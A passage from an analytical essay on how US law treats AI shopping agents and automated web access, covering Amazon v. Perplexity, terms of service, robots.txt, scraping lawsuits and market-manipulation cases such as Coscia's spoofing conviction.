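### Where the argument is weak

The useful question is who controls the Assistant, and the fact that it is not a person does little to answer it. The user chooses the task, while Perplexity's servers determine the clicks. Amazon argued that those servers were directing the visit, while Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in the customer's address at checkout. The court sided with Perplexity on this point but gave no general test for deciding between the person who sets a goal and the company whose system works out how to reach it.

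The lack of a direct connection can't be decisive in every case either. Criminals often attack a target through other people's hijacked computers. The attacker's machine may never exchange a message with the victim's, but it would be very odd to conclude that the attacker had not accessed the victim's computer. Comet differs because the user wants their computer to make the connection. If that difference protects Perplexity, then the user's permission matters a good deal, even though it failed to establish authorization in *Power Ventures*. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, it seems to help decide who accessed the computers, though Smith doesn't put it that way.

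The treatment of *Power Ventures* is thin as well. Smith writes that the two cases differ "in several respects" but gives only one, that the earlier court assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook. Smith concedes that the court's description implied as much. Smith could have drawn a firmer distinction, because Power's own computers were sending requests to Facebook, which is why Facebook tried to block Power's IP address.

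The California claim also deserved more attention than it got. The state's law covers anyone who causes a computer to be accessed, which plausibly includes a company that sends a browser instructions about what to do next. The court said the law focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user, but it didn't explain why the user and the company couldn't both have caused the access.

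### Cases the ruling may not cover

**An agent on the developer's servers.** Some agents, such as OpenAI's cloud browser, run on the developer's machines instead of the user's. The developer's computer then connects to the shop directly, as Power's did to Facebook, so a central premise of the ruling does not hold. One could still argue that the user is accessing the shop through the developer's computer. But a court that relied on the location of the connection would have to treat identical purchases differently depending on whether the program ran in a data centre or on a laptop. Developers could then choose their legal position by choosing where to run their software. The retailer would be no better protected against resellers, who can also run agents on laptops.

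Smith observed that the Assistant cannot operate wholly independently, since it relies on the user's direction and on Perplexity's servers. Suppose instead that someone tells an agent to keep the house stocked with essentials, and three months later it opens an account at a shop the user has never heard of. The CFAA requires a person who intentionally accesses a computer. One could reasonably say that the user intended any visits the errand required to the usual supermarket, but it is a strain to say the same of an unknown shop. If the user did not intend the visit, and nobody at the developer knew of it, then under the reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity* there may be no one who intentionally accessed the shop's computers. The court allowed that, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that counts as entering Amazon's servers, but it did not describe how much control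 that would take.

In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), Ticketmaster sued a company whose software ticket brokers used to grab scarce seats. The law professor Eric Goldman discusses the case in comments added to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, a blog post by the lawyer Kieran McCarthy (2026). Goldman calls the facts murky, but as he understands them, RMG gave its software to the brokers, who ran it themselves, while RMG relayed their purchase requests through many IP addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Goldman wonders whether, under the Ninth Circuit's new reasoning, Ticketmaster should have had to pursue the brokers instead, or whether the old case suggests that Amazon could beat Perplexity under some other law.

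RMG is probably an easier target than Perplexity because requests passed through addresses associated with RMG on their way to Ticketmaster. Without that relay, a company that sold brokers a program to run on their own computers could argue, as Perplexity did, that its customers were the ones accessing the site. The ruling protects the maker of a shopping assistant, but its account of who accessed the computer doesn't depend on the assistant being harmless. The same account would cover a tool that buys one kettle and a tool that buys up a concert's tickets.

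### Who ought to decide

Amazon argues more broadly that a website's owner is best placed to judge which software is safe to let in. It had explicitly told Perplexity to stay out, and it bears some of the consequences if an agent leaks a customer's password or orders the wrong thing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that in September 2026 an Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which the company thinks should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The remark was about an agent other than Perplexity's, but Amazon's position is the same.

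Civil liberties groups saw a danger in giving owners that power under a criminal law. The ACLU and Knight First Amendment Institute's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), as summarized in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), mainly warns that Amazon's reading would discourage journalism and research in the public interest. For example, a shop may well want to forbid a reporter from using software to check whether it shows different prices to different customers. If the shop's refusal is enough to make the reporter's visit a crime, the shop can choose who investigates it.

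Both arguments have force, and Goldman doubts there is an easy answer. Server operators need legal protection against hostile visitors, but they will claim more than they should have. If every site could set its own conditions of entry, people would risk liability for ordinary visits unless they checked the rules each time. But Amazon's refusal was about as clear as it could be, and Goldman asks why the law should not back it.

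Under *Power Ventures*, the owner wins this conflict. The August ruling avoided it. As ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out, the court asked who accessed Amazon's computers, not whether Perplexity had authorization. It did not hold that a customer's permission is enough or overrule *Power Ventures*. If a later court finds that a developer does access a site through its agent, the site owner's refusal could still be decisive.

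The judges wanted to spare users from prosecution as accomplices, but by holding that the user is the one who accesses Amazon, they also made the user the natural defendant if that access is ever unauthorized. Most customers' access is authorized, because Amazon gave them accounts, and in the Ninth Circuit breaking a site's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA. A customer whose permission Amazon had individually withdrawn would be more exposed. Few shops want to sue their customers, so the practical effect is probably the one that Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes, which is that developers may gain some protection from the statute. In a footnote, the judges added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

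### Since the ruling

On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing. According to MLex (2026), it argued that the judges had failed to defer to Chesney's findings of fact and had refused to apply one of the Ninth Circuit's own precedents. It also warned that the ruling weakened owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents". The court denied the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

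Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint, which accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers did. Constantin notes that Amazon relies on contract law in this filing, as it did that same week when it decided to block Muse, Meta's agent. The accusation could also affect the hacking claim. Smith limited the ruling to the record before the court, in which Perplexity's servers exchanged screenshots and instructions with the user's browser but never dealt with Amazon directly. If Amazon can prove that the servers did more, it could argue again that Perplexity accessed its computers, and a court that agreed would have to decide whether the customer's permission was enough.

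## Rules that websites write: terms of service and robots.txt

A retailer that cannot use computer-crime law against an unwelcome AI agent can still set its own rules, and Amazon now relies on its terms of service in its dispute with Perplexity. Most large sites publish terms of service, which are a contract with the people and companies that use the site, and a file called robots.txt, which gives instructions to crawlers. Operators can change either quickly, and retailers have been rewriting both to deal with AI agents, but it is hard to make anyone who dislikes the rules obey them.

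### What the terms forbid

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) set rules for agents, which they define as any software that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone. An agent must include "Agent/[agent name]" in the self-description it sends with every request. It must answer truthfully if asked whether it is a person or a computer, and it must stay away if Amazon asks it to. It may not solve CAPTCHAs or imitate the speed and pattern of human typing. The same wording was still in force in July 2026, according to *Agent Transparency and Access Requirements* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

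The clause on typing protects the traces that detectors such as FP-Agent rely on. But identifying itself doesn't give an agent the right to access the site, because Amazon may limit any agent "at our sole discretion". Another part of the conditions allows only personal, non-commercial use and excludes collecting product listings, descriptions or prices. Read literally, that would stop even an agent that identifies itself from comparing two kettles.

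eBay starts from a ban. Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, set its old and new wording side by side. The old clause already forbade "automated means" of access for any purpose without eBay's permission. Since February 2026 it has also named buy-for-me agents, bots driven by language models, and any process that tries to place orders "without human review". These are examples of what the general ban covers, so an agent that asks its user before paying still needs permission. Morton's comparison of the next revision, *eBay User Agreement Update June 2026*, lists no change to the clause.

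The Missouri Botanical Garden's gift shop allows agents under conditions set out in its *Agent Instructions*. Agents can read product pages without signing in, and can fill a basket and start a checkout through web addresses set aside for software. The buyer must approve the payment when it is made. The shop limits the number of requests from each IP address and tells agents to slow down when they reach the limit.

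The garden probably didn't write these rules. Its shop runs on Shopify's software, and *agents.md.liquid*, a page of Shopify's technical documentation, says that Shopify gives every store a file of this kind by default. The garden's version also urges agents to have their users install Shopify's shopping tool, which sends payments through Shopify's payment service.

| Site | Bans automation? | Requires identification? | Restricts purpose? | Caps volume? |
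|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Data-gathering robots, and any agent told to stay away | Yes, in every request | Personal, non-commercial use only | No stated figure, but Amazon may set limits |
| eBay, as quoted by Morton | Yes, unless eBay gives permission | Not in this clause | No, the ban covers every purpose | Not in this clause |
| Missouri Botanical Garden | Only payment without the buyer's approval | Not in these instructions | No | Yes, per IP address |

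None of these clauses would let a retailer tell the shopper's agent from the reseller's when a console goes on sale. Amazon's naming rule would at best show which agent each buyer was using, and its limit on commercial use depends on the buyer's purpose, which Amazon can't see at checkout. The garden's approval rule would be little more than a nuisance to a reseller, who would have to approve forty payments by hand.

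### When a visitor is bound

Terms of service form a contract only if the visitor agrees to them. Lawyers call terms that a visitor accepts by ticking a box "clickwrap", and terms that a visitor supposedly accepts just by using the site "browsewrap". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the test for browsewrap in a May 2024 order in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*. The operator must show that the visitor actually knew of the terms, or that the site displayed them conspicuously and the visitor did something, such as clicking a button, that clearly signalled agreement. Someone who follows a search result to a product page usually meets neither condition. A shopper with an account has normally clicked to accept the terms, and a company that has received a lawyer's letter quoting the terms knows of them.

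A software agent may tick the box accepting a website's terms when no person has seen them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it agreed to. A user whose agent opens an account may therefore be bound by the site's terms, including any ban on agents.

Scrapers have tested the limits of user agreements more than shoppers have. hiQ Labs had held off LinkedIn under the CFAA, but in November 2022 Judge Edward Chen found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by copying profiles and by using contractors who set up fake accounts. A month later hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and agreed to stop scraping LinkedIn and delete what it had copied.

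In January 2024 Chen decided *Meta v. Bright Data* the other way. Bright Data sells scraped data and the tools to collect it. It had accepted Meta's terms because it had held Facebook and Instagram accounts. But Chen read those terms as governing use of the services through an account, and Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. According to Signal Census' *Reddit v. SerpApi*, Meta dropped the case weeks later, and scrapers learned from it to "stay logged out".

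That lesson was too broad, because the result depended on how Meta had worded its terms. The terms of X, formerly Twitter, cover anyone who views its site, with or without an account, and forbid scraping "in any form, for any purpose" without written consent. When X sued Bright Data, Bright Data argued that it had closed its account and never agreed to anything while logged out. Judge William Alsup rejected that argument in the May 2024 order because Bright Data knew exactly what the terms prohibited and kept scraping, which was enough to bind it. Reddit goes further and argues that anyone who visits its site, human or automated, is bound by its terms, according to Mondaq's *Reddit v. Perplexity*. That would be hard to establish against a casual reader under the test in the X case.

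A website's terms can bind a logged-out visitor if they cover logged-out use and the operator can prove that the visitor knew of them. Contract claims are therefore most useful against established companies that correspond with lawyers. They are much less useful against an anonymous reseller, whom the operator would first have to find.

### What the operator has to prove

X still lost in May 2024. Under California law, a breach of contract has to cause damage, and X had not plausibly alleged that automated visits harmed its servers. When Judge Alsup asked X's lawyer whether the company could tell if Bright Data was intruding, the lawyer answered, "we can't". On X's related claim of interference with its computers, Alsup also held that money spent keeping a visitor out is not an injury. The trial judge in Amazon's case against Perplexity, however, accepted that kind of spending as a loss under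 the CFAA.

In a November order in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, Alsup (2024) let X's claims about access proceed on the basis of its new allegations. X alleged that scrapers made up only 3% to 5% of its total traffic, but 10% to 20% at some moments and 99% of requests to some parts of the site. It said this caused intermittent server failures and forced it to buy extra capacity costing more than $100 million a year. Bright Data replied that it had used the servers exactly as intended. At that stage the judge had to assume that X's allegations were true, so the figures remain unproven.

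X's claim was formally about permission, but X could pursue it only by pointing to harm, which brought it close to an effects-based rule. That makes it harder for a retailer to sue over a shopping agent. One customer's agent ordering one kettle puts no measurable strain on a server, so the retailer would have to point to some other loss.

The retailer would also have to decide whom to sue, because its customers have accepted the terms but the developer may not have. A claim called tortious interference, which X made against Bright Data, may offer a way round this. Bright Data sold a browser marketed for scraping X, and some buyers were presumably X users who had accepted X's terms. Alsup allowed X to argue that Bright Data had knowingly induced those customers to break their contracts and had caused damage by doing so. A retailer could try the same argument against a company that sells shopping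 agents, without suing its own customers.

### When copyright law displaces the contract

X also wanted to stop Bright Data from copying and selling posts, however it obtained them. Alsup dismissed that part of the case in May and refused to revive it in November. X's users own their posts and give X a non-exclusive licence, which lets X publish them but gives it no right to stop anyone else from doing so. X was trying to obtain that right through its terms. Alsup held that this conflicted with federal copyright law because it took away users' choice about who may copy their posts, blocked copying that the law permits as fair use, and restricted the use of facts, such as follower counts, that the law leaves free to everyone. ZwillGen quotes Alsup's warning in the order against letting X create "its own private copyright system".

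X could have asked its users for ownership of their posts or an exclusive licence, but according to the May order, this would have risked its legal protection from liability for those posts.

Alsup's reasoning was unusual. Courts normally ask whether a contract claim is really a copyright claim, and the Ninth Circuit has often decided that it isn't. Alsup instead asked whether the contract undercuts federal policy. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We’ve Been Waiting For* (2024) welcomed this approach but noted that very few cases had used it.

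Later rulings have not settled the question. Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court for breach of contract and related wrongs, alleging that Anthropic had scraped users' posts to train Claude. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that these were really copyright claims. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson, who sits in the same district as Alsup, disagreed and sent it back, as Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims* reports. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) summarises the ruling as holding that copyright law does not displace Reddit's claims. That clearly departs from the result in X's case, though Thompson was deciding which court should hear the dispute, not whether Reddit should win. In New York, a judge dismissed Reddit's non-contract claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment against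 Perplexity and the scraping company SerpApi, ruling that copyright law displaced them, according to the legal news service Mealey's in *Judge* (2026).

Even if other courts follow Alsup, his reasoning will help scrapers more than shopping agents. A company that copies a million prices can argue that copyright doesn't protect facts. But an agent that buys a console isn't relying on any right to copy, so copyright law gives a court little reason to set aside a ban on automated checkout.

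### What robots.txt does

A robots.txt file is plain text, kept at a fixed address on the site. A short one might read:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /checkout/
```

In the first pair of lines, the site asks OpenAI's training crawler to stay off all its pages. In the second, it asks every other crawler to avoid the checkout pages. A crawler uses the group that names it, or the group marked with an asterisk if no group does. If an "Allow" line and a "Disallow" line both match a page, the line with the longer, more specific path applies. The rules depend only on the crawler's name and the page's address, so the format cannot express "one console per customer" or "only for a user's own shopping".

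Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt in 1994, and it became an internet standard, RFC 9309, in 2022. The standard states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and tells operators to use real security measures for anything that needs protecting. It also warns that listing a private page in the file makes its location public.

In a case over OpenAI's training data, the publisher Ziff Davis argued that ignoring robots.txt violated US copyright law, which forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI had encouraged websites to use robots.txt, found that obeying it hindered OpenAI's work, and then reconfigured GPTBot to ignore it. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, held that the claim would fail even if all of this were true, because a robots.txt file stops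 a crawler only if the crawler's maker has chosen to have it obey the file. In an earlier ruling that week, Stein had compared such a file to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass".

Stein's rulings concern one statute. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* points out that the rulings leave open whether ignoring robots.txt can count as trespass or a CFAA violation, though a scraper would certainly cite them. Few courts have discussed these files, and the blog's search of a large legal database found 17 cases.

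An operator might also use robots.txt to prove that a developer had been told about its terms. eBay uses its file to warn that automated checkout may lead to legal action under its user agreement, as Modern Retail's *EBay adds new AI agent policy to its website* (2025) reports. A developer whose crawler collects that warning every day would struggle to claim ignorance of the agreement. European legislators have given machine-readable instructions more weight. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets people copy works for data mining if they have lawful access and the owner has not reserved that right, which can be done in machine-readable form. Signatories to the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to following robots.txt when they crawl the web.

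A site that puts up a real barrier may do better in a US court. In July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer allowed Reddit to pursue circumvention claims against Perplexity and SerpApi under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Whitford (2026), in *Reddit’s US claims against Perplexity AI, scraper survive under DMCA reading*, calls his interpretation of the statute broad. Part of the case concerns Reddit posts that the companies allegedly took from Google's search results. Google had recently done worse with a similar claim against SerpApi because much of what it sought to protect was public fact or other people's work, according to Search Engine World's *Reddit’s DMCA Case Against Scrapers Survives, Despite Google’s Earlier Loss*.

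### Whether a page fetched for a user has been crawled

Cloudflare and Perplexity publicly disagreed in August 2025 over what robots.txt covers. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, each with a robots.txt file that disallowed all bots. It then asked Perplexity's assistant about the sites and got detailed answers. Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, requests arrived from a program identifying itself as Chrome on a Mac, using addresses that Perplexity had not published. It estimated this undeclared traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day. In the same test, ChatGPT read the file and stopped crawling. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared traffic.

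Perplexity argued that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, a company that rents automated browsers to many customers, for Perplexity's own. It said it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that its assistant was not crawling, because it opens a page only when a user has just asked a question, much as a browser opens a page at a user's request. Perplexity said it did not keep those pages for training.

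Koster's original proposal gives Perplexity some support because it described robots as programs that move through the web by following links, and fetching one page on request is a different activity. Other companies make the same distinction. Amazon tells website owners that Amzn-User, which fetches live pages when a customer asks Alexa something, "may not follow all robots.txt directives" because a user can trigger it.

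But a publisher may object to both activities for the same reason. If an assistant summarises an article, the reader never visits the site or sees its advertisements, and a million readers asking separately can cost the publisher as much as one crawler would. Robots.txt lets a site name a user-triggered fetcher and refuse it. A developer that ignores the refusal puts its user's wishes above the site's.

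The disguise is harder to defend. Amzn-User has a published name, so a site can block it by other means even if it ignores robots.txt. If Cloudflare's account is right, Perplexity removed that option too, and the argument about what counts as crawling does not excuse that. A mix-up over BrowserBase could explain most of the daily total, but would not by itself explain undeclared visits to the test sites.

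### Excluding rivals and refusing costs

The retailers that write these rules also have their own shopping agents. Morton notes that Amazon's "Buy For Me" service shows goods from other merchants' websites in Amazon's app, and that small businesses have complained that it uses their product data without consent. eBay's robots.txt bars all automated agents except Google's shopping bot from customers' shopping carts, and eBay has tested agents with OpenAI. The analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas told Modern Retail that every other retailer would also accept only AI companies that had agreed to a partnership. Neither Amazon nor eBay promises in its terms to admit agents that behave well, so a new developer without a deal cannot gain access through good behavior. In *hiQ*, the Ninth Circuit warned that letting platforms decide who may collect public data risked creating "information monopolies".

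Bans also put users at risk. Amazon holds account owners responsible for everything done under their accounts, and its agent rules apply to anyone who uses an agent. Customers may not know how their agent identifies itself or how fast it types, yet either could put them in breach. Amazon can then cancel orders or close the account at its sole discretion, without suing them or proving any damage. eBay users must also pay the company's legal fees if a third party brings a claim over their use of the site, according to ConductAtlas' *eBay User Agreement*, a machine-written summary of the terms as they stood in October 2026.

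Operators reply that they pay for automated traffic even when they don't want it, and the bill could be as large as the $100 million a year that X alleged. They also deal with the customer when an order goes wrong. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has complained that many shopping agents give inaccurate prices and delivery information, though he also expects to find ways to work with them. Mingas (2026) reports in *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist* that eBay's stated aim is to protect human buyers' experience and stop uncontrolled bots from undermining revenue. If operators had to prove harm before refusing anyone, they would have to put up with the harm first. When Alsup dismissed X's claims, he stressed that X could still use CAPTCHAs and traffic limits to protect its servers.

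The cost of traffic is a good argument for capping it, as the botanical garden's shop does, and a cap can apply equally to every developer. It is a weaker argument for a ban that exempts partners, because their agents use the servers too. Errors in orders are a better reason to be selective, since a retailer can test a partner's agent and agree who pays for mistakes. Protecting revenue is a more awkward reason. eBay earns significant revenue from promoted listings, and an agent told to find the cheapest kettle may ignore the promotions, which may be why the customer wants an agent. A small shop that refuses such agents loses some sales to competitors, but a marketplace that buyers can't easily avoid could use the same clause to keep price comparison off its site.

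## Rules that turn on intent: market manipulation

Amazon allows only personal use of its site, but it cannot see at checkout what a buyer plans to do with a console. Financial regulators cannot see a trader's purpose either, yet in several market manipulation offences that purpose is all that separates a crime from ordinary business. Courts have had to decide which purposes are unlawful and what would prove them. Both tasks have been easier for orders that traders cancel than for trades that go through.

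### Intent, knowledge and motive

People intend a result when they act to bring it about, or when it is a step in their plan for getting something else. They can know that a result will follow without intending it. For example, a market maker may know from experience that it will cancel 98 of its next 100 orders. It doesn't intend to cancel any particular one, because it would welcome a trade at the price it is offering.

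Motive is the reason behind an intention. A spoofer intends to cancel an order, and the motive is to sell something else at a better price. Honest traders also want better prices, so motive alone rarely distinguishes them from spoofers.

Intent can also be conditional. A trader might bid $20 a share for 500 shares, intending to cancel only if bad news arrives. Most honest orders involve a plan like this, so a rule against intending to cancel has to exempt conditional plans, or it would cover nearly everyone who trades.

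Congress banned spoofing on US futures exchanges in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act. (A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date.) The ban applies to anyone who bids or offers "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Each knowing violation carries up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*.

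The definition does not depend on the order's size, how long it lasts or whether the price moves. Read literally, it covers a trader who sends one small order to test a new connection, intending to cancel it at once. A prosecutor is unlikely to bring that case, but honest traders have reason to worry about a felony that can differ from their daily work only in intent. Davis Polk notes complaints from traders and others in the industry that the wording could cover many legitimate kinds of trading.

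### The case against Michael Coscia

Michael Coscia, a trader from New Jersey, was the first person a jury convicted under the new provision. For about ten weeks in 2011, he ran two programs on futures exchanges in Chicago and London. The jury found him guilty in 2015 of six counts of spoofing and six of commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the convictions and described one round of copper trading in detail. The prices below use the exchange's notation, in which the smallest possible change is 5.

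1. Coscia's program offered to sell five contracts at 32755, slightly above the market price.
2. It then placed large orders to buy at 32740, 32745 and 32750, so that demand seemed to be rising.
3. Another trader bought the five contracts at 32755.
4. The program offered to buy five contracts at 32750. It also placed large orders to sell, for 184 contracts in all, at 32770 and then 32765, so that supply now seemed plentiful.
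5. Someone sold it five contracts at 32750, and it cancelled the large orders.

The round took about two-thirds of a second and gained the smallest possible price difference on five contracts. Coscia's programs repeated it tens of thousands of times, placing more than 450,000 large orders and making $1.4 million, or roughly $3 per large order.

Much of the evidence came from the exchanges' records and from experts who analysed them:

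| Measure | Coscia's large orders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share traded on, London exchange | 0.5% of 24,814 orders | 52% of his 6,782 small orders |
| Share traded on, Chicago exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Share open for more than one second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders |

The exchange's investigators also calculated traders' order-to-fill ratios, the average size of the orders a trader showed to the market divided by the average size of the orders that were filled. Coscia's was about 1,600%, while other traders' ranged from 91% to 264%.

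Coscia's cancellation rate by itself would have proved little. He pointed out that high-frequency traders, who use software to trade in fractions of a second, cancel 98% of their orders. His rate for large orders in London was close to that, at 99.5%. The difference between the cancellation rates for his large and small orders is much harder to explain. A compliance director from the London exchange testified that most traders use orders of roughly one size, with one cancellation rate. Coscia used two sizes, and his small orders in London were about 100 times as likely to trade as his large ones.

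Even that gap could have an innocent explanation. Coscia's large orders sometimes put up to $50 million at risk, and he testified that cancelling them quickly was common sense. He had also told the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, that he had noticed more trading when one side of the market was larger than the other. The records show that he avoided trading on the large orders, but they don't show why he placed them.

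The evidence on that point came from Jeremiah Park, the programmer who wrote Coscia's software. Park testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and pump the market. Park understood this to mean getting a reaction from other traders' algorithms. The software cancelled the large orders when a set time had passed (usually a few milliseconds), when someone accepted part of a large order, or when the small order had traded in full.

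An honest trader might adopt the second of these rules, since a sudden sale can mean that the seller knows something other traders don't. An honest use for the third is harder to find. After selling five copper contracts, Coscia wanted to buy five back at 32750. He already had a large order to buy at that price, but his software was designed to cancel it at that moment and replace it with a small one, so he had evidently never wanted the larger quantity.

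When the CFTC asked Coscia why only the large orders had these safeguards, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." Ripple concluded that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing, but that the jury could easily find it from the evidence as a whole. Prosecutors had both the trading pattern and testimony from Park, the programmer, so the case doesn't settle whether the pattern alone would have been enough. Park could testify only because Coscia had to explain the tactic to someone, and there would be no such witness if a program had learned it by trial and error.

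Coscia also relied on the idea of conditional intent. He argued that prosecutors were drawing an empty distinction between orders a trader means to fill in certain circumstances and orders a trader means to cancel in certain circumstances. Ripple answered with two common kinds of lawful order. A stop-loss order sells a holding once the price reaches a chosen level, and a fill-or-kill order lapses unless it can trade in full immediately. Traders mean both to be filled if particular events occur, whereas Coscia always meant to cancel his large orders.

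The line is less clear than Ripple suggests, because Coscia's cancellations also depended on conditions, and a few of his large orders did trade. But he cancelled those orders either after a short time or once another trader began to accept them, so there were almost no circumstances in which he wanted the trades he was offering.

### Whether the ban is too vague

The US Constitution forbids criminal laws so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what they prohibit, or that officials can enforce them arbitrarily. Coscia objected to the spoofing law on both grounds. He said that Congress had not really defined spoofing, because it put the explanation in brackets after a term it wrongly assumed the industry already understood. The CFTC had not issued a rule to fill the gap. Ripple held that the words in brackets are the definition and gave traders fair notice.

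On enforcement, Coscia argued that because high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, no "tangible parameters" distinguish his intent from theirs. Ripple answered that people whose conduct a law clearly forbids cannot complain that it might be unclear for somebody else, and that Coscia had commissioned software to do exactly what this law forbids. Ripple added that the need to prove intent limits prosecutors, who can charge someone only if they believe a jury will find that the person meant to cancel the order when placing it.

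The first answer was enough to uphold the conviction. The second addresses notice well, since traders know their own plans, but it is less reassuring about enforcement, because investigators have to start from records that honest traders also produce. The intent requirement protects an honest trader at trial, but by then the investigation may have gone on for years. Many cases also end before any court examines the inference of intent. In 2017 Citigroup agreed to pay $25 million and the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi $600,000 to settle spoofing cases. Davis Polk observes that neither settlement included an analysis of how the traders' strategies revealed an unlawful intent to cancel.

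Davis Polk advises trading firms to write down the purpose of each strategy early on and to explain any automatic cancellation rules. A record made before trading began is better evidence than an explanation written after a subpoena arrives, so the advice should help honest firms. A dishonest firm can also file a misleading memo, though emails showing a different intent would undermine it.

### Trades that nobody cancels

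A spoofer misleads others by displaying an order without wanting it to be filled. Suppose instead that a trader buys 100,000 shares at the market price, pays for them and tells no lies. A purchase of that size tends to push the price up. This is investment if the trader wants the shares, but if the trader wants only the higher price, regulators may call it open-market manipulation, which means manipulating a market through genuine trades that anyone is free to make. No single trade looks irregular, even in complete exchange records.

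In 1991 Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued that the law should not prohibit such trading. They could find no objective feature that sets manipulative trades apart, and thought the only workable definition depended on the trader's state of mind. Under that definition, a manipulator means to move the price, does not believe it would have moved anyway, and profits only from having moved it. Fischel and Ross doubted that courts could identify this state of mind reliably and feared that a ban would discourage useful trading. They would have allowed genuine trades whatever their purpose, and left fictitious trades and lies to the law of fraud.

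They also thought that manipulation by genuine trades mostly deters itself. Suppose a trader's purchases push a share from $10 to $11, at an average cost of $10.50. The trader's sales then push the price back to $10, bringing in an average of $10.50. The trader gains nothing and pays fees twice. To profit, the trader would have to move the price more by buying than by selling, which is difficult to arrange. Steve Thel, another legal scholar, used empirical studies and court cases to dispute both this claim and the pessimism about courts.

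The argument is weakest when the trader has a second position that depends on the same price. Suppose the trader also holds a contract that pays $1,000 if the share price is $11 at noon. The trader can buy shares in the morning, collect at noon and sell the shares in the afternoon. The share trades still earn nothing, but the trader profits from the contract.

Gina-Gail Fletcher, a law professor who wrote about the problem in 2018, agrees with regulators that apparently legitimate trades can be manipulative, but thinks intent is the wrong test. According to a summary by CAIA, an association for investment analysts, she argues that inferring intent from patterns and timing encourages traders to invent innocent explanations afterwards, which they are sophisticated enough to do well. She also objects that the test covers failed attempts that hurt nobody, so enforcing it wastes effort and may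 disturb the market. If a strategy is sure to lose money, she sees no need for regulators to intervene.

The point about failed attempts is the least convincing, since punishing them may deter people whose next attempt would succeed. Fletcher mainly proposes that courts and regulators should work out when genuine trades harm a market and act on that. European Union law already has effects-based rules of this kind, which forbid some trades because of their effect on prices, whatever the trader meant. An effects-based rule avoids guessing at a trader's state of mind, but the regulator must estimate what the price would have been without the trades. The regulator also needs a way to decide which price movements are harmful, because every large honest purchase moves prices too.

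### Knowing that a price will move: the DRW case

The CFTC ran into both problems when it sued the trading firm DRW and its founder, Don Wilson. DRW held futures whose value depended on interest rates. The exchange took bids into account when it set each day's settlement price, which determined how much money one side of the contract paid the other. DRW's bids raised the settlement price in its own favour. DRW argued that the contract was worth more than its price, so the bids were honest offers to buy.

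Judge Richard Sullivan heard the case in a four-day trial without a jury in December 2016, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *District Court Issues Significant Decision on Market Manipulation Standard* (2018). He ruled for DRW almost two years later. Skadden's *Federal District Court Dismisses CFTC Price Manipulation Claims* (2018) reports that Sullivan saw no disagreement that the defendants "knew that their trading practices" would raise the settlement price. But this knowledge was not enough, because the CFTC had to prove a specific intent to create an artificial price, meaning one that does not reflect genuine supply and demand.

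Sullivan found that the CFTC had proved neither the intent nor an artificial price. Bracewell's *Bring Out Your Dead!* quotes the passage in which he wrote of the agency's "abject failure" to produce evidence. He also called some of the reasoning of the CFTC's expert circular. A price does not become artificial because somebody wants it higher. If DRW was willing to pay more than others, its willingness was part of the demand.

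Goelman, in *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC*, describes Wilson's efforts to move the price as "admitted (and successful)". Goelman was the CFTC's enforcement director at the time of the trial and is hardly neutral, but his description shows that a regulator could establish that a trader tried to move the price and succeeded, and still lose the case.

Sullivan's distinction is necessary, because without it anyone who held a contract would risk liability for bidding for more of it. But it also makes manipulation very hard to prove in a market with few other traders, where regulators have little to compare a suspicious price with. The ruling applied the law as it stood before Dodd-Frank, which gave the CFTC more powers.

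### Jane Street and the Bank Nifty index

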